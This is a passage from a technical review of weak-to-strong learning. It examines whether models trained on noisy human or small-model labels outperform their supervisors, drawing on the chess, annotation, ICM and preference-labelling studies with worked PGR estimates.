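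Suppose a student trained on human labels repeats 50% of the annotators' mistakes, and a student trained on gold labels makes 35% of the same mistakes. The human labels account for the difference of 15 percentage points. If a student trained on the small model's labels repeats 40% of that model's mistakes, and the gold-trained student makes 30% of them, the small model's labels account for 10 points.

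To allow for slips, researchers could also check how often a second annotator repeats the first one's mistakes. If the second annotator repeats 50% of them, a student that also repeats 50% predicts those mistakes as well as another person does. Repeating the experiment with larger students would show whether the trend Burns and colleagues found reverses. If the imitation argument is right, larger students will copy fewer of the small model's mistakes but as many or more of the annotators'.

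No published study appears to have compared how easily a strong model imitates human errors and a small model's errors. Rączkowska and colleagues came closest, but they compared sellers' mistakes with artificial errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicts how much the student gains, but all its supervisors are models. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that gains depend on how well the two complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. Researchers could use stored labels to calculate the same similarity between a crowd and a student before fine-tuning, which would show how many of the crowd's mistakes the student already shares.

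## Can a model trained on non-expert human labels outperform the people who gave them?

A student model can copy many of its annotators' mistakes and still be more accurate than they are. The most direct test would be to run Burns and colleagues' three-step experiment on a multi-annotator dataset. A brief search found no such experiment, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from chess, language learners who labelled text, and research on a method meant to replace human labels.

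### A chess model that beat its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models (50 million parameters) from scratch to predict the next move in games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess website. The models processed each game as a string of text, one character at a time, without the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

The researchers trained each model only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. They rated the model by having it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess program. If the model couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

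The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should win about 95% of the available game points, so the model with the 1000 cap was far better than anyone it had learned from. The model with the 1500 cap didn't exceed it.

The two successful models beat their caps only at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it expects a human to play it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can't beat the best player in the data. If each of *k* players is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, and the model learns their behaviour perfectly, then its average result *R* is simply the average of theirs:

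R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest Rᵢ

At a temperature near 0, the model always plays the move it considers most likely, which amounts to a majority vote of the players. In between, samplers usually raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of players would find the best move and the other 40% would split evenly between four bad ones. At τ = 0.5, the model finds the best move with probability

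0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.9

But suppose only 30% would find the best move, 50% would fall for the same trap, and the rest would split evenly between two other moves. The model then finds the best move 25% of the time at τ = 0.5, and almost never when τ is near 0.

The players' errors therefore need to differ. The proofs cover one player who sometimes moves at random, and a group of players who each play well in different kinds of position and randomly elsewhere. Most of the benefit of a low temperature came from large improvements in a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder.

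Zhang and colleagues link the third model's failure to less diverse training data. It's also possible that a network this small, which is never shown the board, can't play much better than 1500 no matter who it learns from. The other two models stopped at about the same level.

A classifier scored on accuracy always gives its top answer, so it automatically gets the benefit of low temperature, but a chatbot that samples its answers may not.

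This is good evidence that a model can average out errors that real people made. The model must also average across similar positions, since after about 15 moves most games reach positions that no other game contains. But it had no prior knowledge to elicit, because everything it knew about chess came from the weak players' games. The study also has no strong ceiling, such as the same network trained on expert moves, so PGR can't be calculated.

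### Language learners as annotators

An older study, *Rethinking Annotation* (Yoo, Putri and colleagues, 2022), tested annotators who could be expected to be weak because they were still learning the language of the text they labelled. It recruited 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian. Half could use a dictionary, and the other half got a machine translation. Native speakers labelled the same items. The table gives the scores as percentages, using F1 instead of accuracy for the last two tasks.

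| Task | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative reviews | 70% | 83% | 84% | 90% |
| Natural language inference | 70% | 64% | 66% | 76% |
| Finding names | 80% | 85% | 78% | 90% |
| Reading comprehension | 66% | 79% | 77% | 85% |

More proficient learners were not always more accurate. Beginners did worst on reviews and reading comprehension but scored highest of the learner groups on NLI. This could be chance, because the groups were small, but some NLI errors also had little to do with knowing the language. In one item, the first sentence is about people standing at a street corner in France and the second is about people touring a factory. The gold label was "contradiction", but both the learners and the native speakers chose "neutral" because it wasn't clear that the sentences were about the same people.

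Taking a majority vote among the learners nearly closed their accuracy gap with native speakers. The majority label was wrong on an average of 21.5 of 120 items, compared with about 19 for native speakers.

Yoo and colleagues also wanted to know how well a model would learn from these labels. Because 120 items per task were too few to train on, they took 10,000 items from each original dataset and replaced the gold labels with simulated ones that had the learners' error rates for each class. They trained BERT models on these simulated labels. The models had knowledge from pretraining, though far less than a current model has.

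The paper's main result is that these students reached 94.44% of the performance of models trained on gold labels. This figure doesn't account for how accurate the human labels were, so it isn't a measure of performance gap recovered (PGR). If the labels are 95% as accurate as the ceiling model, a student can reach 94.44% without improving on them.

The error counts allow a rough estimate of PGR for some tasks. On English reviews, the learners' majority label was right 86.7% of the time, the student scored 89.1% and the ceiling was 89.6%, giving a PGR of about 0.84. On Korean reviews, PGR is about 3 because the student scored four points above the ceiling. On Korean NLI, PGR is meaningless because the labels were more accurate than the ceiling model. The gaps are too small, and 120 items too few, for any of these estimates to be reliable.

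The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the votes. When they simulated labels from the full spread of votes instead of the majority, the student trained on native speakers' labels scored 70.7% on English reviews, 15 points below the one trained on learners' labels. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to frequent disagreement among the native speakers on this task.

A bigger problem is that the simulation matched the learners' error rate for each class but put the errors on random items. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that simulated errors like these usually do less harm than real ones, so even the good result on English reviews is weak evidence that a student would outperform real learners.

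### Guessing an author's gender

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that is in some ways the opposite of the chess one. The human labels contained almost no information, but the model already had a lot of knowledge about the task.

Each item was a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task was to pick the one more likely to be by a man. Wen and colleagues chose this task because pretrained models are much better at it than people, and because the bloggers had reported their own gender, which gives a gold label that doesn't depend on annotators' opinions. They weren't trying to make models better at the task.

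The annotators were five native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, hired through Upwork, a freelancing website. Each pair got five labels. The annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs and 53.8% of the time on 48 training pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 53.8% matches 129 correct labels out of 240. If all five annotators had flipped coins, they would have done at least this well about 14% of the time, so the training labels may have contained no information. A majority vote wouldn't have helped much, because if five people are each right 53.8% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 57% of the time.

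The researchers put these labelled pairs in the model's prompt as examples, instead of fine-tuning the model on them, and then asked it about the test pairs. With gold labels in the prompt, the model got about 80% right. With the human labels it did clearly worse, but the paper shows this score only in a chart, so an exact PGR can't be calculated.

It also isn't obvious which accuracy to use for the supervisors. Suppose the model had scored 70%. Its PGR would be (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5 if we use the annotators' score on the test pairs, but 0.62 if we use the accuracy of the labels it was trained on. The annotators' test score is the standard choice, but with only 100 pairs, that score could easily be off by several points.

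### Was it the labels that helped?

A high PGR on this task wouldn't show that the model had learned anything from people, because the model was already more accurate than the annotators with no labeled examples in the prompt. Wen and colleagues reported that it scored about 65% on the gender task without examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated parts of their study in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* and found a score of about 75%. The difference may come partly from the format of the prompts, which ended with a stray space in the original code.

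The model did significantly worse with randomly labelled examples in the prompt than with no examples. The annotators' labels were close to random, so they might also have lowered its performance. If the model scores 75% without labels and 70% with them, its performance gap recovered (PGR) could be 0.5 even though the labels made it worse.

On other datasets, by contrast, random labels helped a lot. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score with no examples and its score with many gold-labelled ones, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's score. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its score with gold-labelled examples. The examples seem to show the model what kind of question it faces and how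 to answer, even when their labels are random.

An experiment with human labels in a prompt therefore needs two controls that use the same model, one with no examples and one with the same examples but shuffled labels. Only a gain over both would show that the model had learned something from the annotators' judgements. Fine-tuning experiments should have these controls too, although a model trained on thousands of labels has more opportunity to learn what they have in common than one given 48 in a prompt.

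### A method that replaces the annotators

Wen and colleagues included the human labels mainly as a baseline for their own method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels the data itself. The search starts with a few randomly labelled items, typically eight. At each step it picks another item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the existing labels, and fixes any contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both being marked correct. It keeps the change if this raises a score that rewards labels the model can predict from one another and penalises contradictions. It also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. On the gender task, the model reached 79.7% with the resulting labels, against 80.5% with gold labels. But the search can only find a distinction that the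 model would draw without guidance. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

A few people who knew about the preference for the sun could easily have conveyed it, even if they mislabelled some of the poems. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs human input, such as a task description. Human labels can supply knowledge of the task or information about what people want, and the gender experiment tests only the first.

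In another experiment, Wen and colleagues corrupted gold labels at random until they were as accurate as ICM's labels, then compared the two sets in prompts. The model did much better with ICM's labels. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students, by contrast, random errors were the easiest to overcome. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. The model may have given the same wrong answers anyway, in which case ICM's errors did no harm, while random errors made the examples in the prompt harder to understand. Human annotators' errors might have either effect, depending on how closely they match the model's own errors.

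ICM may be less reliable than the paper suggests. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On the gender task it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. They had confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar trouble. A simpler method, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples while avoiding contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap between using no examples and using gold-labelled ones, so the case for doing without human labels on these datasets doesn't depend on ICM. But Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such methods may fail where a widespread human misconception is more prominent in the model than the truth.

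### Fine-tuning on people's preferences

The comparison on Alpaca is closer to a weak-to-strong experiment because it used a realistic amount of human data for fine-tuning. Each training item had two answers to a request, and one person had marked which was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 2,048 of these items and tested it on 933 others, where the gold label was the majority choice of four people.

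The model trained on human labels agreed with the gold labels 65.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the model trained on ICM's labels and 65.2% for the one trained on GPT-4o's labels.

ICM's 2.5-point advantage, which Wen and colleagues describe as substantial, could be due to chance, because the test had only 933 items. If exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the items, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.9 points.

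The paper also doesn't report how often a single annotator agreed with the four-person majority, so readers can't tell whether the student outperformed the people who labelled its training data. There is no strong ceiling either, because each training item has only one label. The gold label is a crowd judgement, so even a high score wouldn't show that the model had outperformed the crowd.

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with crowdsourced labels on only one of the three datasets, although the abstract can give the impression that ICM beat them on all three. On the other two, GSM8K (school maths problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), they compared ICM only with gold labels. The gold labels did slightly better, with 78.1% against 77.0% on GSM8K and 92.0% against 90.9% on TruthfulQA.

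Models trained on human labels may do much better with more labels. Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 items to about 30,000 for GSM8K and Alpaca. The models fine-tuned on the datasets' own labels, which in Alpaca come from people, improved by about ten points. The label-free methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some fell to near chance within one or two passes through the data. The researchers didn't test ICM at this size.

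Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training sets teach the model something new instead of just drawing out what it had already learned. For Alpaca, another possible explanation is that a model trained on 30,000 single votes can average out more random disagreement than one trained on 2,000, as the chess models did with many players' moves. Comparing the model's gains with a majority vote on the same items would help separate these explanations, but it would require more than one label per training item.

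### Reward models with and without human labels

Wen and colleagues ran a larger test with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during RLHF. In the first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (June 2025), they trained two reward models based on Claude 3 Haiku on nearly 400,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. One used Anthropic's production-grade human labels. For the other, ICM labelled 6,000 of the comparisons, and an initial reward model, trained on those 6,000, labelled the rest.

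On RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, the reward model trained without human labels got 75.0% and the one trained with them got 72.2%. The researchers then used each to train a chatbot. Another Anthropic reward model rated the chatbot trained without human labels higher in 60% of head-to-head comparisons. Neither chatbot was very good. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and on more data, beat the human-supervised chatbot 92% of the time.

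A later version of the paper has more mixed results. After 250,000 training episodes instead of 20,000, the two chatbots were about equal on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human labels were better for maths and code, where right answers are clearer.

These labels didn't necessarily come from non-experts, and the paper doesn't report how accurate the labellers were, so a reward model that scores 72.2% may be better or worse than the people whose labels it was trained on. The comparison shows only which labels produced the better reward model.

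In the later version, both Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4 made worse reward models when trained on 512 human-labelled comparisons than on 5,000 labelled by ICM. This is a fair comparison if human labels are scarce and unlabelled data is plentiful, but the ICM dataset was almost ten times as large.

When both methods had 5,000 comparisons, ICM did slightly better with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but human labels did better on average with Claude Sonnet 4. Much of the difference came from RewardBench's hard chat questions and its maths questions, where most of the reward models were close to chance but Claude Sonnet 4 trained on human labels reached 66%.

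Wen and colleagues still expect label-free methods to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at a task, as on the gender task. The stronger of the two models gained more from the same 5,000 human labels, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The labels evidently supplied information that it hadn't inferred without them, and the weaker model couldn't use them as well.

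## Do human labels or model labels train the better student?

Wen and colleagues got mixed results on Alpaca and on Anthropic's reward-model data, and they mainly compared human labels with labels from a strong model. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the alternative to human labels is labels from a small model. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, compared these two directly by training the same students twice on the same items, once with human labels and once with a small model's.

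### A labeller with 125 million parameters

The main dataset was HH-RLHF, which has about 100,000 usable training pairs of chatbot answers. Crowdworkers had picked the more helpful and harmless answer in each pair. Tao and Li split the data in two and used the human labels in the first part to fine-tune OPT-125M, the smallest model in Meta's OPT family. They first trained it to write the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model saved before DPO.

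For the second part, they set the human labels aside and had OPT-125M supply new ones. Its score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* was

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the probability the trained model gives the answer, π₀ is the frozen copy's probability, and β is a constant. The answer with the higher score got the "preferred" label. If DPO had made one answer twice as likely as before and the other only 1.2 times as likely, the first one won.

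The students then went through the same two training steps on the second part of the data, with either OPT-125M's labels or the original human labels. Tao and Li trained OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families. Each student answered test prompts, and a separate reward model built on Mistral 7B scored the answers.

Students of every size and model family did about as well when trained on OPT-125M's labels as on human labels, or better. The table gives scores for two of the students and includes two other small models as labellers. OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2 before fine-tuning.

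| Source of labels | Score of OPT-1.3B student | Score of Mistral 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |

The result held with two other reward models as evaluators. It also held on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries that people had compared. Even when OPT-125M had learned from only a sixteenth of the human labels, roughly 6,000 pairs, the OPT-1.3B student came close to the one trained on human labels.

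The apparent advantage of model labels could be due to chance, at least for OPT-1.3B. Over five more random splits of the data, OPT-1.3B averaged 4.81 with model labels and 4.67 with human labels, and Tao and Li give the variances as 0.12 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference is then √((0.12 + 0.14)/5) ≈ 0.23, which is larger than the 0.14 difference between the averages. Model labels have a larger advantage for Mistral 7B, but Tao and Li repeated the runs only for OPT-1.3B.

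### How much weaker is the small model?

OPT-125M chose the same answer as the HH-RLHF crowdworkers on 60.6% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's own researchers did only slightly better, agreeing with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, according to a 2022 report by Bai and colleagues, who built HH-RLHF at the company. People also often disagreed about which answer was better in other datasets. For the data behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of about 73% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77% in a second group. On TL;DR, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

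We can estimate accuracy from these rates. If two people each pick the more popular answer with probability *q*, independently of each other, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 63% then means that *q* is about 0.755. The small model agrees with such a person 60.6% of the time, so it must pick the popular answer about 71% of the time, four or five percentage points less often than a single person does. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every pair is equally contested, which is certainly false.

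Tao and Li's analysis of the disputed pairs allows a second estimate. OPT-125M and the crowdworkers disagreed on 39.4% of pairs. On 44.3% of those, the reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher, which leaves 55.7% for the human choice if we ignore ties. Everywhere else the two sets of labels are identical. By the reward model's scores, the human labels were therefore right more often by

0.394 × (0.557 − 0.443) ≈ 0.045

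or 4.5 percentage points. GPT-4, as a second judge, preferred OPT-125M's choice in 46% of disputed cases. Tao and Li emphasise that the small model's choice was better nearly half the time, but a coin flip would do slightly better than that.

So people were probably the better labellers by a small margin, and the students trained on their labels still had no measurable advantage.

### Why the student lost so little

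Many of the disputed pairs were close calls. When OPT-125M and the crowdworkers agreed, the reward model scored the chosen answer an average of 2.27 points above the rejected one. When they disagreed, it scored the crowdworkers' choice only 0.36 points above OPT-125M's. One disputed pair answered a question about which vegetables have the most health benefits. The human-preferred reply asked whether the person meant nutrients in particular, while OPT-125M's choice named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage.

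Tao and Li also took 100 agreed pairs and 100 disputed pairs and asked GPT-4 ten times which answer in each pair was better. GPT-4 gave its more frequent answer 84% of the time on the agreed pairs and 66% on the disputed pairs. In ten flips of a fair coin, the more frequent side comes up about 62% of the time on average. GPT-4's choices on most disputed pairs were therefore nearly random, and a wrong label on such a pair does little damage.

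A control experiment with OPT-1.3B as the student supports this explanation. Tao and Li flipped a random 39.4% of the human labels, so that the resulting labels matched the originals exactly as often as OPT-125M's labels did. They then trained students on all the pairs, only those where the new label matched the human one, or only those where it didn't.

| Pairs used for training | Agreement with human labels | Student's score, OPT-125M's labels | Student's score, random flips |
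|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6% | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only those that agree | 100% | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only those that contradict | 0% | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Random flips did far more harm than the same number of disagreements from the small model. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with artificial errors, by contrast, random errors were the easiest for a student to overcome. Random flips probably did more harm here because they also affected the clear pairs, where they teach the student to prefer a plainly worse answer.

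In the bottom row, a student trained entirely on labels that contradict human judgments still gained about 1.8 points over the untrained model, provided that OPT-125M produced those labels. Much of the improvement must therefore come from learning to write chatbot answers at all, regardless of which of two similar answers the label favours. Training on a random 60.6% of the human labels also gave almost the same score as training on all of them (4.57 against 4.63). The evaluation is therefore better at separating bad labels from decent ones than decent labels from good ones.

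### Human labels at one end, model judges at the other

OPT-125M had itself learned from thousands of human labels. Training on that many labels averages out many individual errors, as it does for students trained on single votes. Tao and Li were therefore comparing raw human votes with human votes smoothed by a model.

Replacing OPT-125M with a bigger labeller trained on the same human labels, either OPT-1.3B or Llama 3 8B, made little difference to how well the OPT-1.3B student did, as we'd expect if the human labels set the limit. The student did somewhat worse with labels from GPT-4, which worked from a written prompt and wasn't trained on the human labels. This doesn't show that OPT-125M is a better judge of answers than GPT-4 in general, since only OPT-125M had been fitted to this dataset.

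Tao and Li argue that their students didn't simply imitate the small model, OPT-125M. They scored how similar each model's answers were to the ones people had preferred. A student's scores correlated more strongly with those of the human-trained student (R² of 0.58) than with those of OPT-125M (0.49). This is weak evidence, because the two students started as the same pretrained model and would probably write alike whatever their labels.

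The bigger weakness is that every evaluator was a model, when the obvious check would have been to have people compare the students' answers. Reward models learn from preference data too, and they may favour the same surface features that a small labeller picks up, such as length or a confident tone. GPT-4's results were less decisive than the reward models'. When it compared answers from the two versions of five students, it preferred the model-supervised version about half the time. That suggests a tie, and with 100 prompts the margin of error for each student is about ten percentage points.

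The study undermines the assumption in weak-to-strong research that a small model is automatically a weaker supervisor than a person. On short chatbot answers, a model with 125 million parameters can label nearly as accurately as crowdworkers. Researchers who want a human-sized gap between supervisor and student would have to measure the accuracy of both the small model and the people. The finding may not extend to tasks with clearer right answers, where careful people agree far more often, or to much stronger students.

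### When human comparisons are the gold label

Burns and colleagues also ran their three-step experiment on preferences, using comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. The design resembles Tao and Li's, except that human comparisons served as gold labels. The student's score was how often it predicted the human labeller's choice.

PGR was poor, usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Training the student beforehand to predict the text of all the answers, good and bad, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding early stopping at the ideal moment, which requires gold labels, brought it to 0.3 to 0.4. Bootstrapping, in which a chain of models of increasing size each supervises the next, didn't help. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman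 models.

Tao and Li present their results as a challenge to this conclusion, but the two studies measured different things. Burns and colleagues count an error whenever a small model contradicts a person, and they treat the human-trained model as the upper limit on the student's performance. In Tao and Li's study, a reward model scored only about 56% of these disagreements as errors by the small model, and the student could outperform the human-trained model.

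It's tempting to blame the low PGR on noisy gold labels, but random noise can't be the cause. Suppose each gold label has a probability *e* of being flipped. A model that is truly right with probability *a* will then score

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

If a fraction *e* of the gold labels in a binary task are flipped at random, the gaps between the measured accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling all shrink by the same factor, 1 − 2*e*. This factor cancels out of the performance gap recovered (PGR). For example, if the true accuracies are 70%, 80% and 90% and a quarter of the gold labels are flipped, the measured accuracies are 60%, 65% and 70%. PGR is 0.5 in both cases, though the smaller gap makes it harder to measure precisely.

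Consistent habits among the labellers can lower PGR. If they tend to favour long answers, the ceiling model learns this from their labels and scores higher on the test as a result, while the student learns it only as far as the small model did. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 70%, for a PGR of 0.1, and suppose half of the ceiling's ten-point lead over the supervisor comes from predicting such habits. Without them the gap would be five points and PGR would be 0.2. That is still a weak result, even with this generous allowance, and Burns and colleagues list the contrast with their other language tasks as an open question.

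Another possible explanation is that the two kinds of student do different tasks. A reward model has to rank every pair, including the close ones, whereas a chatbot only has to write a good answer, so uncertainty about close pairs does little harm to its performance. The models and data also differ, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

Researchers could find out by scoring the same students on both predicting human preferences and writing answers. A student trained with DPO can do both, because it has its own reward function *r*(*x*, *y*) with which to rank held-out human comparisons. Tao and Li call accuracy on human preferences a questionable metric because the preferences are noisy. But random noise lowers both students' scores without changing which is better on average, so it is more a reason to use a large test set than to drop the metric. If the model-supervised students predicted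 human choices badly but still wrote good answers, the two studies would be compatible.

### Two comparisons with large labellers

Two 2026 studies in specialist fields also trained the same students on human labels and on model labels. The labelling models are much larger than the students, so these studies are evidence about label quality but not about weak-to-strong learning.

In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) trained four students, all small language models already trained on cybersecurity text, to recognise tweets that report a concrete cyber threat. Two annotators with cybersecurity expertise labelled 2,000 tweets. The researchers kept the 1,897 on which the annotators agreed and set aside 400 of those for testing. Llama 3.3 70B labelled another 11,451 tweets using a written definition. The table gives the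 students' average F1 over five training runs.

| Student | 1,497 human labels | 1,497 model labels | 11,451 model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 95.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| CySecBERT | 95.1 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| SecRoBERTa | 93.5 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 94.7 | 91.7 | 92.6 |

Human labels gave every student an F1 about three points higher than an equal number of model labels did. With more than seven times as many model labels, the gap fell to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The model labels cost less than $0.70 in total, including the tests to choose a labeller. Combining both sets beat human labels alone for only one student, SecRoBERTa.

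The experimental setup favours the human labels. The same two annotators labelled the test set, so students trained on their labels could also learn how they applied the definition. Removing the tweets they disagreed on also made the human training set cleaner, while Llama's set kept any ambiguous tweets it contained. With only five runs per student, no pairwise difference could reach statistical significance in the test Kurniawan and colleagues used.

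The task in the other study, *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026), was to match paragraphs of international accounting standards with the passages they apply to in company accounts. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled about 20,000 pairs, and people labelled the pairs on which the models disagreed. The researchers then trained one version of a small BERT-based search model on 1,616 matching pairs from the human labels, and another on 4,930 matching pairs from those on which all three models agreed.

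Neither source was clearly better. For accounting rules that also appeared in training, human labels did slightly better. One version of the student had a relevant passage among its top five results 7.8% of the time with human labels and 5.7% with model labels, and the other had one 6.2% and 4.7% of the time. For new rules, model labels did better on the top 15 results, by 48% to 32% for one version and 40% to 36% for the other. But there were only 25 new rules, so the 16-point lead amounts to four rules, and the student with that lead did better with human labels when only the top five results counted.

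The confidence intervals overlapped in every comparison. Akasukpe and colleagues take this as support for using model labels in place of expert ones, but a test this small could easily miss a real difference. The two sets of labels also differed in more than their source. There were three times as many model labels as human labels, and the model labels came from easier pairs, on which all three models agreed, while every human label came from a pair on which the models disagreed. Three analysts all labelled 161 of the pairs that divided the models, and any two analysts agreed only 65.8% of the time.

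## Do methods designed for small-model supervisors carry over to human labels?

Researchers used small models as supervisors when they developed most methods for improving on plain weak-to-strong training. Some of these methods need only the supervisor's labels. Others need new answers on demand, a probability for every option, or the numbers inside the supervisor's network. Human annotators can supply these only partly or not at all.

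### The confidence loss

The confidence loss from Burns and colleagues needs only the weak labels and the student's own predictions. On a yes-or-no task, let *w* be the probability of "yes" in the weak label, *p* the student's probability, and *r* the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The loss on an item is

(1 − α) × CE(*p*, *w*) + α × CE(*p*, *r*)

where CE is cross-entropy. This has the same effect as ordinary training on a blended label, (1 − α)*w* + α*r*. The weight α rises from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

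Suppose the weak label is 0.3 and the student predicts 0.8, so *r* is 1. With α at 0.5, the blended label is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, it is 0.825, so these students become slightly more confident in an answer that the weak label contradicts.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training.

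The formula also works with human labels, but a single vote is always 0 or 1, so it influences the student more than a probability near 0.5 does. In the example, a "no" vote would lower the blended labels to 0.5 and 0.75.

The rounding step is harder to transfer. Burns and colleagues rounded up the half of each batch with the highest probabilities, because they had balanced their datasets so that half the answers were "yes". For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the share of each answer from the weak labels. In DICES-350, the share of unsafe conversations estimated from the crowd's labels would be 26 percentage points lower than the experts'.

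Ambiguous items are another problem. If annotators split evenly and α is 0.75, the blended label gives 0.875 to whichever answer the student rates more likely. Once α reaches 0.5, the blended label can never give the other answer more weight, even if every annotator chose it. This helps when the student is more accurate than the annotators. When the student gets an item wrong, the human labels for that item can lower its confidence, but any correction has to come from other items.

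The student's early answers therefore matter a lot. Students trained on small models' labels often learned the task before they learned the labels' errors, but not with the real errors that Merdjanovska and colleagues studied. If much larger students also learn real errors early, the confidence loss could reinforce those errors.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did not test the confidence loss on human errors. The closest evidence is from AlleNoise, where early-learning regularization, which similarly protects a model's early predictions, made no difference to the damage from sellers' mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' tests with artificial errors, the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate, although the gain was small when the prompt contained the weak label.

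### Asking the same question several times

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) try to identify the wrong labels before training. They ask the small model each question several times, changing the order of the answer options or, for maths problems, having GPT-4o reword the question. If the answers vary, the label is probably unreliable.

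They use this in two ways. The first is a filter. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers are answer *k*, the entropy of the answers is −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, which is 0 when they are all the same and rises as they spread out. Guo and Yang keep the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. The second method keeps every question but multiplies the training loss on each answer by a weight:

weight of answer *k* = exp(*p*ₖ/0.2) / Σⱼ exp(*p*ⱼ/0.2)

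If four of five answers agree, the majority answer gets a weight of 0.95 and the other gets 0.05. If the split is three to two, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

The table shows accuracy with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, with the same amount of training data for each method.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Plain training | Filtering | Weighting | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
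| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.1% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 89.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 40.4% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 51.0% | 60.9% |
| ETHICS (moral judgements) | 79.0% | 60.5% | 80.4% | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 5.8% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 12.6% |

Across four pairs of models and four datasets, filtering beat plain training in 14 of 16 cases, though half of those gains were under one percentage point. Burns and colleagues had less success with a similar method, which kept only the 5–20% of weak labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. It helped when about 60% of the labels were right but stopped helping at 70–80%. Individual annotators' votes in SNLI match the gold label 89% of the time, so filtering them may help little.

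Guo and Yang write in their introduction that researchers could apply their method "seamlessly" to human annotators, but all their experiments use models as supervisors. In their limitations section, they warn that human subjectivity and variability may cause problems that their reliability estimates don't handle, and they call for further work on annotators' bias and expertise.

A researcher could ask the same person a question twice to catch careless mistakes. But people remember their answers and may repeat them to be consistent, which is presumably why the VariErr annotators waited at least a month before their second round. Changing the order of the options would also reveal less than it does with a small model, since a careful adult is unlikely to choose an answer because it is labelled "A".

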